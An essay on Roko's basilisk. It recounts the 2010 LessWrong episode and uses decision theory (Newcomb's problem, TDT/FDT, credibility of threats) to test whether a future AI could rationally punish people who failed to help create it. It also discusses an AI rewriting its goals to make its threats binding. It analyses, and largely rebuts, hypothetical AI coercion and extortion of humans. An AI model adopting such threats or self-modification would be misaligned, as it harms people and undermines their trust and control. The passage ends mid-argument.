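# Retroactive punishment threats by future AI and whether they can be credible

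## The 2010 argument and its premises

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people for not having helped to create it. It is named after Roko, a user of the community blog LessWrong who published the argument there in July 2010, and the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. On LessWrong, a "basilisk" came to mean any information that harms the people who learn it. Understanding Roko's argument would put a person at risk because the AI would punish people who had foreseen it and failed to help, but spare those who had never thought about it.

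This odd story raises a question in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. A threat here means a plan to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying out the plan would also leave the threatener worse off. The target is the person whose choice the threatener wants to influence. Unlike a mugger, who is present when his victim chooses, Roko's punisher does not exist yet when its targets choose, and by the time it exists their choice lies in the past. Retroactive punishment could influence people only if they foresaw it, and it would give them a reason to act only if the threat was credible, meaning that they had good reason to expect the agent to carry it out.

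### What Roko claimed

On 23 July 2010 Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He was writing for people who gave money to reduce existential risks, such as human extinction. A day earlier he had written about how hard these people found it to give all they could without neglecting their families. In the new post he imagined a future in which things go well and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, runs the world for humanity's benefit. He made a worrying suggestion that this AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income, according to the central passage preserved on LessWrong's reference page about the episode.

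The AI in this scenario is benevolent. Its goal is "coherent extrapolated volition", which means roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, coined the term. Such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, because more than 150,000 people die every day and it could save many of them. If the fear of punishment made donors give more, the AI would arrive sooner, so punishing might be justified on utilitarian grounds. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

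*Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a wiki critical of LessWrong, includes a longer extract in which the threat applies only to a narrow group. People who had ignored the problem would enjoy a world of plenty, while perhaps the least generous half of existing donors would live in hell. Giving more out of fear would not clearly help, since Roko thought that donors who reasoned this way were even more likely to be punished. This is presumably because a threat is only worth making against someone who responds to it. To escape the threat, he proposed buying a lottery ticket and firmly resolving to donate any winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer wins, and the resolution would count as having done one's share.

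Roko meant his argument as a case against building such an AI. In the comments he proposed to replace coherent extrapolated volition with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". When another commenter remarked that threats of torture would bring the institute that hoped to build the AI an angry mob rather than donations, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob. In most retellings, he is asking for money. Both versions share the premise that if people build this AI, it will punish those who held back. Roko found the punishment unacceptable and concluded that nobody should build an AI with that goal. In the retellings, the AI's arrival is more or less given, so people should help.

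Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in the comments, deleted the post and its discussion within hours, and banned the topic from the site until October 2015. In his deletion notice, he cited "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" as a reason. This claim had some basis. Roko had mentioned a person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, who had nightmares about the idea, and RationalWiki's editors later received emails from readers who were frightened even though they thought it silly. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler also writes of "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. Yudkowsky later said he had never believed that Roko's AI would punish anyone, partly because of how much a target would have to know about it. He had feared that somebody might repair the argument, and he thought nobody would benefit from reading it.

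LessWrong's users mostly did not accept the argument, although the ban gave rise to a story that they had, which the magazine *Slate* repeated in 2014. Commenters objected at once that an AI which already existed would gain nothing by torturing people over past decisions. LessWrong has an obvious interest in reporting this on its page, but RationalWiki, which has the opposite interest, also describes the deleted threads as full of counterarguments. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) covers 3,083 respondents. Of the 1,469 who answered whether Roko's argument was correct, 1,055 said no, 339 said yes but thought that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 75 (about 5%) said yes without qualification. Eight of those 75 had also said that they did not know what the basilisk was. About a fifth of those who answered a separate question had at some point felt anxious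 about the basilisk, and more than half of these added that they worried about everything. The respondents chose themselves and answered six years later, so the survey is weak evidence of what users thought in 2010, but its results are still hard to reconcile with the story that they had accepted the argument.

### Six premises

Roko did not number his assumptions. In the popular version, which ends with the advice to help, the argument needs six.

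1. An agent that would punish in this way may well come to exist. It is not enough that powerful AI is likely. This particular kind of AI has to be likely, and likelier than agents that would punish the opposite conduct. (See "Misspecified goals that would favour punishment" and "Whether the threats of different possible agents cancel".)

2. The agent wants its own creation to have happened, and preferably early. Roko derived this from benevolence, since an earlier start saves lives. A drive for self-preservation is another possible source, although wanting to go on existing and wanting to have come into existence are different wishes. (See "Self-preservation and the wish to have been created".)

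3. The agent can harm the people concerned, or copies of them. Many of the targets may be dead by then, which is why the retellings usually have the AI simulate them. The threat then works only on people who care what happens to a copy. (See "Threats carried out on copies and in simulations".)

4. Punishing is rational for the agent although the past is fixed. The commenters of 2010 aimed their first objection here. (See "What makes a threat credible" and "Updatelessness and punishment after the fact".)

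5. People today can foresee the punishment. A vague fear will not do, because their expectation has to depend on what the agent would really do. If they would be just as afraid of an AI that only seemed likely to punish, the AI can skip the punishing. (See "Timeless decision theory and what the target must know".)

6. Foreseeing the punishment, they should comply. (See "Refusing to give in as a policy" and "When both sides can commit".)

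The premises depend on one another, and the fourth depends in particular on the fifth and sixth. If nobody can foresee the punishment, or if everyone who foresees it refuses to give in, the agent gains nothing from being the kind that punishes, whatever theory of rationality it follows. Someone who rejects the sixth premise therefore removes some of the reason for the threat, as well as resisting it.

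RationalWiki's editors also point out that several conditions together are less probable than any one of them alone. This is right, but I doubt it would reassure a frightened reader, who can reply that even a small probability of something terrible enough is worth acting on.

### Expected utility

That reply relies on expected utility. Utility is a number for how good or bad the agent considers an outcome. To calculate the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability if the agent performs the act, then adds up the results. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

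Let *c* be the target's loss from complying, *H* the harm of the punishment, and *p* the probability that the AI comes to exist and punishes this person for refusing. If compliance brings complete safety, complying has an expected utility of −*c* and refusing has one of −*pH*, so complying is better whenever *pH* is greater than *c*. A few months after his post, Roko wrote that he wished he had never come across these ideas, and put the probability of the harm he feared at something like 1 in 500. At that probability, complying is better if the punishment is more than 500 times as bad as the sacrifice. A very long period of torture easily meets this condition, which is why so many writers compare the basilisk to Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

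The sum is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, which depends on whether the AI would have a reason to punish. That in turn depends on how a rational agent treats choices that other people have already made. Decision theorists disagree about this because "the probability of an outcome if one performs the act" can be interpreted in more than one way.

### Newcomb's problem

Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the phrase to mean ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how likely each outcome is on the supposition that it performs the act, and treats the act as a piece of evidence like any other:

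$$V_{EDT}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. The agent lists the possible states of the world that its act cannot affect, gives each a probability that stays the same whichever act it chooses, and works out how well each act would do in each state:

$$V_{CDT}(a) = \sum_k P(k)\,U(a,k)$$

The two rules usually agree, but they recommend different choices in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. You are shown a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already guessed your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone.

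If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box is strong evidence under EDT that the million is inside, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the sure $1,000, or $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes only the opaque box, and would do so at any accuracy above 50.05%.

A CDT agent reasons that the predictor has already left. If *q* is the probability that the million is in the box, taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. So the CDT agent takes both. Its defenders add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would always want you to take both. The usual reply is that people who reason this way nearly always get $1,000, while people who don't nearly always get a million.

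### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own copy

The prisoner's dilemma gives the same disagreement without a mysterious predictor. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's move. With the amounts that LessWrong's page uses, your own payoffs are these:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10 | $0 |
| You defect | $15 | $1 |

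In a prisoner's dilemma, you get more by defecting whatever the other player does, but you each get $1 if you both defect and $10 if you both cooperate. If the other player is an exact copy of you who reasons as you do, you will both make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each and $1 each.

An EDT agent therefore cooperates, because its own cooperation is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates too. Even if the copy is a poor one, an EDT agent still cooperates with these payoffs as long as the two players make the same choice more than 62.5% of the time. A CDT agent defects. It holds the probability that the copy cooperates fixed at some value *q*, so it expects $10 × *q* from cooperating and $1 + $14 × *q* from defecting, which is larger for every *q*. It knows that the copy will do the same, but CDT considers only what a choice causes, and the agent's choice does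 not cause the copy's.

For the fourth premise, the AI is the person in front of Newcomb's boxes and the humans are the predictor, the reverse of how popular accounts of the basilisk tend to cast them. The AI chooses last, after people have given or withheld their help based on a guess about what it would do. Sparing them is like taking the extra $1,000, because it saves the resources that punishment would use, whatever they did. A CDT agent would spare them, so a target who knew that the AI followed CDT would have no reason to fear punishment.

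EDT does not make the threat credible either, at least for an AI with good records. An EDT agent that did not know how people had behaved might treat its own readiness to punish as evidence that they had helped. Once it knows who gave what, punishing people provides no new evidence about their choices and still uses resources. The fourth premise therefore needs either a further motive for the AI or a different theory of rational choice. Roko chose the latter, using Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

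## What makes a threat credible

Blackmailers and nuclear powers make credible threats without using timeless decision theory. Carrying out such a threat often leaves the threatener worse off, so they face a milder form of the AI's problem, which is that punishing a victim who has already refused is a waste. Game theorists know several ways around this, each of which depends on something the threatener does before the target chooses or stands to gain afterwards.

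The usual test of credibility is subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965. Each player has a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own. A subgame is the rest of the game from any point at which the players know everything that has happened so far. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the policies are also in equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. A threat passes only if carrying it out would still be the threatener's best option after the target refuses.

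### The inheritance case

LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk* reduces Roko's story to two people. Alice may leave money to Bob, who has not been born yet. If she leaves him nothing, he may later do things she would hate. The page gives no amounts, so this example assumes that leaving the money would lower Alice's utility by 20 units and raise Bob's by 20, and that punishing her would lower his by 5 and hers by 100. Bob will certainly exist, know what she did, and be able to harm her, so the only remaining question is whether he would have a reason to.

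| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves the money | −20 | +20 |
| Alice keeps it and Bob spares her | 0 | 0 |
| Alice keeps it and Bob punishes her | −100 | −5 |

Backward induction solves the game by starting from the last choice. If Alice has left nothing, Bob gets 0 for sparing her and −5 for punishing her, so he spares her. Alice can work this out in advance. She therefore expects 0 if she keeps the money and −20 if she gives it away, so she keeps it.

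The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which Bob's policy is to punish a refusal and Alice leaves the money. Neither can gain by changing alone, because Alice would lose 100 instead of 20 if she refused, and Bob never has to carry out the punishment if she leaves the money. But the equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because if Alice did refuse, following his policy would give Bob −5 when he could have 0.

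A fairly small chance of punishment would be enough to make Alice pay. If *p* is again the probability of being punished for refusing, she does better to leave the money whenever 100*p* is greater than 20, or *p* is above 20%.

Bob benefits from Alice's belief, and punishing her later cannot change what she believed. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2014, writing that a blackmailing AI would much prefer that people believe in the blackmail without its using any resources to carry it out. In the version on LessWrong's page, Alice can also read Bob's source code, which would only hurt him if he followed causal decision theory (CDT).

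An ordinary blackmailer is around before his victim decides, and can use the time to push *p* above the threshold.

### Binding oneself and handing over control

The most direct method is to give up the option of backing down. Suppose Bob is alive before Alice decides and can sign an irrevocable order to punish her if she refuses, which lowers his payoff by *k*. Alice would see that refusing now leads to −100, so she would give. Bob would end up with 20 − *k*, so he would sign if *k* were less than 20. The economist Thomas Schelling popularized the idea that someone who wants to deter another person can gain by having fewer options. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka gives the example of a small country that deters a larger one because it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal.

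Promises raise the same difficulty. In a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker stranded in the desert promises a passing driver $1,000 on reaching town, where he will no longer have any reason to pay. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, values being left behind at −$1 million and supposes that the driver can tell a lie from the truth 70% of the time. A CDT agent knows it would not pay, so it faces an expected loss of $700,000. If it could bind itself in a way the driver was sure to see, it would lose only the $1,000, so being able to bind itself would be worth up to $699,000. The hitchhiker can at least look for a way to do this, because he is in the desert before the driver decides.

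An AI might bind itself by rewriting its own goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a game very like the inheritance case, in which an AI threatens a person who does not believe it. They suggest that the AI could give itself a strong aversion to breaking its word, much as a vengeful person needs no further reason to retaliate. In their view, an AI would usually do this only if it expected the change to serve its old goals, it cared how others would treat it, and others could at least partly observe its goals.

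An AI that wanted to influence people in the past would not meet these conditions. If it rewrote its goals in 2060, nobody deciding in 2010 could have observed the change, and by its old goals it would have nothing to gain from their reaction. Roko supposed that the AI might have "precommitted" to punish donors, but the AI did not exist when a commitment could have influenced them. Once it exists, it can commit to punishing people who have yet to choose, but that would be an ordinary threat against its contemporaries.

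A threatener who would back down can also hand control of the punishment to someone or something that would not. Kavka mentions people known to be eager to punish, machines that retaliate automatically, and the threatener's own future self, altered so that it would carry out the threat. Bob cannot hand control to any of these before he exists.

A group of people alive today could publicly build an AI with an unalterable instruction to punish everyone who had refused to help. The people the group threatened could inspect the plans and might have good reason to be afraid. The threat would come from the group, and the AI would carry it out. This is possible in principle, but it requires people who want such a machine and can guarantee that it will obey.

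### Reputation and the chain store

A threatener who expects to meet many targets may punish one to frighten the rest. Selten's chain-store paradox (1978) shows why this is attractive and why it is hard to justify. A chain has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one potential competitor decides, in turn, whether to enter the market. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which gives them both 0.

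In the last town, the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it will share the market, and the competitor enters. The competitor in the nineteenth town knows that a price war there would not deter the twentieth, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 40.

Most people would expect the chain to fight. If its readiness to fight keeps the first 17 competitors out, and it shares the market with the last three, it earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2, or 91. Even if ten of the 17 enter and it fights them all, it earns 41. Selten thought deterrence matched how people actually decide, although it failed the test of subgame perfection. Deterrence can pass that test if competitors think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An early fight then makes this seem more likely to them, so even a chain that dislikes fighting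 may gain by fighting early.

All this requires later competitors to see what happened to earlier ones. The targets of retroactive punishment all choose before the AI can punish any of them, as if all 20 competitors had opened their shops before the chain opened its first. A price war in the first town would come too late to influence the others. If an earlier AI had punished people who were reluctant to help it, that might give people some evidence about later AIs, but the earlier AI would have been using its own resources to build a reputation that benefited other AIs.

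Even among contemporaries, an AI's reputation may count for less than a person's. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI that can rewrite its goals has less to lose by breaking its word, because it can regain trust by changing itself again. Others who knew this would rely less on its concern for its reputation.

### Seeming irrational

Schelling also observed that being irrational, or at least seeming so, can be an advantage. In Parfit's example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and the robber can see that threats no longer affect him. A threatener can use the same tactic. If he seems irrational enough to punish however much he would suffer for it, his victim may not want to risk defying him.

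In the inheritance case, let *w* be the probability Alice assigns to Bob being someone who would punish her no matter what he loses by it. If *w* is above 20%, she pays even if she is sure that a sane Bob would spare her. A blackmailer in the same room can raise *w* by smashing the furniture, but Bob cannot raise it through his later behaviour, because *w* depends on what Alice already knows about the sort of person who may come later.

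The doubt may still be reasonable, and if the punishment is terrible enough, a tiny *w* will do. But a future AI that merely wanted to have been helped would gain nothing by justifying the fear. Whatever the fear did for it happened before it existed. An AI that liked punishing people would be a real danger, although its punishments would not strictly carry out a threat, since they would leave it no worse off. (See "Misspecified goals that would favour punishment".)

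### Punishing for a later audience

Bob might punish Alice to impress people he has yet to deal with. Suppose a reputation for harshness would be worth *R* to him. Punishing her then gives him *R* − 5. If *R* is greater than 5, he does best to punish her, and Alice, reasoning by backward induction, leaves the money. This requires no unusual decision theory. Alice has good reason to expect punishment if she can foresee the audience and its reaction.

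Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI that quickly became the strongest agent in the solar system might still expect to meet its equals elsewhere in the universe one day. It might therefore treat life on Earth in whatever way would send them useful signals about its goals.

This could explain why an AI would spend resources on punishing people who could no longer help it, but not why it would pick out those who had failed to help create it. A rival considering an attack wants to know how the AI responds to attacks, and nobody who meets the AI later can delay its creation. Sparing Alice would not make the AI look unreliable either, since it never told her that it would punish her. The punishment might frighten people who could still obstruct the AI's later projects, but the AI could threaten those people directly and punish the ones who disobeyed.

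The signal might also put off potential allies. As Miller and colleagues note, a blackmailer would rather avoid a victim inclined to take costly revenge, but anyone looking for an ally would prefer an agent that cares about treating its allies well. An AI that tortured people for giving too little to charity might deter some blackmailers but alarm every potential ally. Alice would need to know which effect was larger before she could tell whether *R* was above 5, or even above zero.

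### Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

Backward induction assumes that a rational agent, after a refusal, does whatever is best from that point on. Some philosophers deny that rational agents always do this. The question seemed urgent during the Cold War, when the intention to retaliate might have been the only thing preventing a nuclear attack, even though actually retaliating would have killed millions of innocent people.

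Kavka describes a "special deterrent situation", in which a defender can probably prevent a terrible offence only by really intending to harm innocent people if it happens. This intention would very likely deter the offence, and the threatened harm is similar to or smaller than the harm of the offence. But if the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

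Kavka concludes from this that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. A rational and good person cannot form such an intention, however, because he recognises conclusive reasons against the act. It may therefore be right for him to corrupt himself by starting a process that will turn him into a person who would retaliate. These paradoxes arise because a deterrent intention affects other people whether or not the act follows, and if it succeeds, there is never an occasion to carry it out.

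Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, is about forming an intention when there is no enemy to deter. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable device detects whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money is in your account by morning, whether or not you then drink. Most people would accept a day's illness for $1 million. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Since you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink.

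*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) traces the philosopher David Gauthier's reasoning to cases where forming an intention maximises an agent's expected utility but carrying it out does not. Gauthier argued that forming such an intention can be rational and, in a 1984 paper on deterrence, that if forming it is rational, acting on it is too. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin, 1985) makes a similar claim about permissibility, that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

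In the inheritance case, suppose again that Bob is alive early enough to form an intention that Alice can detect, and that it gives him a 90% chance of getting the money. His expected utility is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5, or 17.5, compared with 0 without the intention, so he should form it if he can. If Alice still refuses, Gauthier's 1984 argument implies that Bob should punish her at a loss of 5, because a rational plan requires it.

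Gauthier had argued that someone who accepts deterrent policies "cannot consistently reject the actions they require". David Lewis replied in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that there is no inconsistency, because he was judging two different actions: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." In his view, Bob would be right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to carry it out.

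Lewis also raised a better argument on Gauthier's behalf. To give yourself an intention, you would have to implant something that would motivate you to fulfil it. That would be a desire, and acting on it would then be instrumentally rational. Lewis answered that if the new desire clashes with the rest of what you want, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies that one desire but fails to serve your desires as a whole.

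Parfit also rejected Gauthier's step from rational intention to rational action. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), which returns to an argument that had earlier failed to convince Gauthier, he held that it can be rational to make yourself irrational, as the man with the robber in his house does, but that what you do as a result is still irrational. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, likewise argues that a good reason for intending to drink the toxin does not become a good reason for drinking it.

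Gauthier later gave up the part of his view that would support the basilisk's threat. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he still defended keeping promises that one had reason to make, but no longer defended carrying out threats that had failed. The difference is whether the agent ends up better off than if he had never made the promise or threat. The hitchhiker who pays $1,000 in town is much better off than if he had made no promise and been left in the desert. If Bob punishes Alice after she refuses, he ends up with −5 instead of the 0 he would have had without threatening her.

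Even Gauthier's earlier view would not have given a future AI a reason to punish. His argument starts from an intention that was worth forming, so the agent must have had it, and others must have been able to respond to it, before the time to act. By the time Bob can intend anything, Alice has already refused. He is like someone who first hears of the billionaire's offer on the afternoon he would drink the toxin, after the deadline for forming the intention has passed.

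Bob is not in one of Kavka's special deterrent situations either. Those arise only where a bluff would probably fail because the other side would see through it, so Kavka expected few real cases. Someone who died before Bob was born could hardly catch him bluffing, unless she could predict what he would do.

Prediction could take the place of an early commitment. Topper compares it to a reputation that an agent has before it has done anything, because others can partly see how it makes decisions. He defends functional decision theory, the published successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory and faces an accurate predictor acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, even if it never had the chance to commit. How well prediction replaces commitment depends on the predictor's accuracy. In Bob's case the predictor is Alice, who would have to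 predict the behaviour of someone who does not exist yet.

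## Timeless decision theory and what the target must know

Alice's prediction could take the place of the commitment Bob was born too late to make, but only if it depends on what he would really do. In 2010, Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory (TDT), which covers how an agent should take account of other people's predictions of it. Using TDT and the amounts in the inheritance case, we can calculate how closely Alice's choice would have to follow Bob's real policy before he had a reason to punish her.

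### The decision as a node in a graph

TDT uses causal graphs, in which each node stands for something that could turn out in more than one way and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the predictor's guess to the contents of the opaque box. The contents and the agent's act each have an arrow to the money she takes home. To evaluate taking both boxes, a CDT agent sets the node for her act to that value, removes any arrows leading into it, and follows the arrows leading out. None leads back to the guess, so she treats the million as equally likely to be there whatever she does.

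Yudkowsky added another node, which stands for the result of the agent's computation. An agent who decides by reasoning is carrying out a computation, and she does not know the result until she finishes, much as someone halfway through a long division does not know the answer. Arrows run from the node to its descendants, which are the agent's act and whatever else depends on the same computation, such as the act of an exact copy or the guess of a predictor who has accurately worked through the agent's reasoning.

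A TDT agent lists the possible results of her computation. For each one, she sets the new node to that result and works out how its descendants would change, leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. She then calculates the expected utility of each result and acts on the one with the highest.

In Newcomb's problem, if an agent following timeless decision theory supposes that her computation outputs "take one box", she must also suppose that she will take one box and that the predictor is 99% likely to have predicted this. Her expected values are therefore the same as an EDT agent's, and she leaves the $1,000 behind. In a prisoner's dilemma against her own copy, she can only suppose that both cooperate or both defect, so she cooperates. The theory is called "timeless" because a computation isn't tied to a particular time, so a predictor can reach its result a week before the agent does.

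TDT and EDT agents can choose differently when a correlation has a source other than the agent's computation. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) illustrate this in *Functional Decision Theory* with a problem from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1 million. An EDT agent refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A TDT agent smokes, because nobody worked through her reasoning to decide whether to give her a lesion. The lesion is therefore not a descendant of her computation, and her risk of cancer is the same whichever she chooses.

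Yudkowsky argued for treating the two problems differently. Suppose that before the predictor guesses, someone offers a CDT agent a contract that binds her to take one box. She would sign, because signing makes the million more likely. She would turn down a contract never to smoke, because it would do nothing for her health.

The difference matters for Bob too. If stories about vengeful machines frightened the public, and an AI trained on the same stories became vengeful, fear and punishment would be correlated only because they shared a cause, like smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem. The public would have read the same stories and been just as afraid if the AI had turned out merciful, so a TDT agent would not count that fear as an effect of its policy.

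### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), TDT's successor, keeps this method and describes the decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" In the notation used earlier for EDT and CDT, the value of an act is

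$$V_{FDT}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(f(x)=a))\,U(o)$$

where *f* is the function and *x* is the situation the agent faces. The term "do" means that the agent supposes the output set to *a* and works out the consequences, which is different from learning that the output is *a* and treating it as evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the function and the things that compute it "subjunctive dependence". They compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, and their designs may differ, but if one shows 7336, the other almost certainly will too. A fault in one would weaken the link without removing it, so an imperfect predictor can still give an FDT agent a reason to take one box.

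Many decision theorists reject this approach. Defenders of CDT say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she rewards anyone who takes one box, however they reached the decision. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that their account is wrong. The basilisk depends less on who is right than on whether a future AI would follow such a theory.

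A gap in the theory matters more. An agent using TDT or FDT has to judge what would be different if a function gave an output it does not actually give, which is like asking what else would change if 6288 plus 1048 equaled 7337 instead of 7336. The answer seems clear enough for an exact copy of the agent. But neither theory has a general method for deciding whether someone's rough impression of an agent is a descendant of the agent's computation, and a rough impression is the most anyone has of a future AI.

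### When punishing pays

On LessWrong's page about the basilisk, Alice has read Bob's source code, so she in effect has a copy of it in her head. If Bob follows TDT, he can recognise that this connects her decision with his. The page compares them to two copies of one program in a prisoner's dilemma, which is slightly misleading, because a copy of Bob would have to reach the same conclusion as Bob, whereas Alice works out what Bob will do and then makes her own decision. She could predict the punishment perfectly and still refuse to pay.

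In the graph here, the new node stands for Bob's answer to the question of whether to punish Alice if she refuses. One arrow runs from it to his later action and another to her prediction, which influences her choice. Let *h*₁ be the probability that she leaves the money if Bob's real policy is to punish a refusal, and *h*₀ the probability that she leaves it if his real policy is to spare her. The difference *h*₁ − *h*₀ measures how much her choice depends on his policy. Bob has to calculate both probabilities as a TDT agent would, by setting the node, so a mere correlation like the one between smoking and cancer adds nothing to the difference.

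With Bob's payoffs of 20 for the money, −5 for punishing and 0 for sparing her, his expected utilities are

$$V(\text{punish}) = 20h_1 - 5(1-h_1) = 25h_1 - 5$$

$$V(\text{spare}) = 20h_0$$

Punishing is the better policy when 25*h*₁ − 5 is greater than 20*h*₀. Dividing by 25 gives

$$h_1 > 0.2 + 0.8h_0$$

| Chance that Alice pays a Bob who would spare her (*h*₀) | Chance of paying a Bob who would punish her that *h*₁ must exceed |
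|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 100% | 100%, which is impossible |

If Bob's real policy does not affect Alice's choice, *h*₁ and *h*₀ are the same number *h*. The condition becomes *h* > 0.2 + 0.8*h*, which is impossible because it requires a probability greater than 1. So without dependence, Bob never gains from a policy of punishing, however frightened Alice is. If she is certain to leave the money, the two policies are equally good for him, because he never has to carry out the punishment. If there is any chance that she will refuse, a policy of punishing her leaves him worse off by 5 × (1 − *h*) on average.

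This calculation lets Bob compare the two policies as if he did not yet know what Alice had done, although by the time he can punish her he will probably have found out. (See "Updatelessness and punishment after the fact".)

The condition may look easy to meet, because a target who judges Bob's policy only slightly better than chance could be worth threatening. Suppose Alice judges his policy correctly with probability *r*, whichever policy he has, and pays only if she judges that he would punish her. Then *h*₁ is *r* and *h*₀ is 1 − *r*, and a policy of punishing benefits Bob if *r* is above 5/9, or about 56%.

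But a sensible Alice might not act on such a poor judgement. She prefers losing 20 to running more than a 20% risk of losing 100. If she initially thinks Bob is equally likely to punish or spare her, and then judges that he would spare her, the probability that he would punish her is still 1 − *r*. She will keep the money only if this is below 20%, so she has to be right more than 80% of the time. If she is less reliable than that, she pays regardless of what she concludes about him, and Bob gets his 20 whether or not he would have punished her.

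A worse punishment makes this problem more severe. If Alice stood to lose 1 million units instead of 100, she would pay to avoid any risk above 0.002%. Starting from the same even odds, she would have to be right more than 99.998% of the time before she would keep the money. People who give in to any threat that is terrible enough, as in Pascal's wager, would give in even to an agent that was never going to punish anyone, so their fear gives the agent no reason to carry out the threat.

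If Alice were already hesitating between paying and refusing, quite weak evidence about Bob could decide her choice, but it would still have to be evidence that would have been different if his policy had been different.

### Real and pretended policies

Bob would rather be believed than have to punish anyone. Yudkowsky compared this in 2014 to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where your best outcome is that the other player cooperates because they think you will cooperate if and only if they do, and you then defect. To rule this out, the other player needs what he called "very strong knowledge" of you. In the basilisk's case, the AI would defect by torturing nobody while letting people go on believing that it will.

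This changes what *h*₀ has to measure. Alice could probably tell a Bob who seemed vengeful from one who was openly kind, but Bob can also seem vengeful and then spare her. If Alice cannot distinguish this pretender from a Bob who would really give up 5 units to punish her, she pays each with the same probability *h*. The pretender can expect 20*h* and the real punisher 25*h* − 5, which is less unless *h* is exactly 1. Bob therefore has a reason to punish only if Alice can detect the pretence.

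People's picture of a future AI can fit both an AI that would punish them and one that would not bother. This can happen without any deception by the AI, which cannot deceive people alive today because it does not exist yet.

Yudkowsky thought that two AIs might overcome the difficulty if they knew each other deeply and were both eager to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. He wrote on the same occasion that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target for such blackmail even if they tried. He had already hinted at this in his angry comment of 2010, which said that only thinking about a blackmailing superintelligence "in sufficient detail" could give it a motive. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to do so knew the detail, and he was not sure that he knew it himself.

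According to LessWrong, Roko thought the AI would single out people who had considered the argument because they had a better chance of simulating its source code in their heads. His standard for a simulation was much lower than Yudkowsky's. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), the LessWrong moderator Raemon sides with Yudkowsky. He writes that a human vaguely imagining a future AI "does not count". He would want at least a planet-sized brain to simulate one well enough to make a specific deal with it, though he does not claim to have calculated that size.

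### Modelling only one step

A frightened reader can reply that anyone who can add can predict that the calculator will show 7336, without knowing how its circuits work. Perhaps Bob is just as predictable. If his decision depends on one short argument, that punishing people who refuse makes people more likely to comply, then Alice can predict his decision by following that argument and ignore the rest of his mind, however vast it is. On this view, reading about the basilisk is enough to connect a person's choice with the AI's, because both have gone through the same reasoning.

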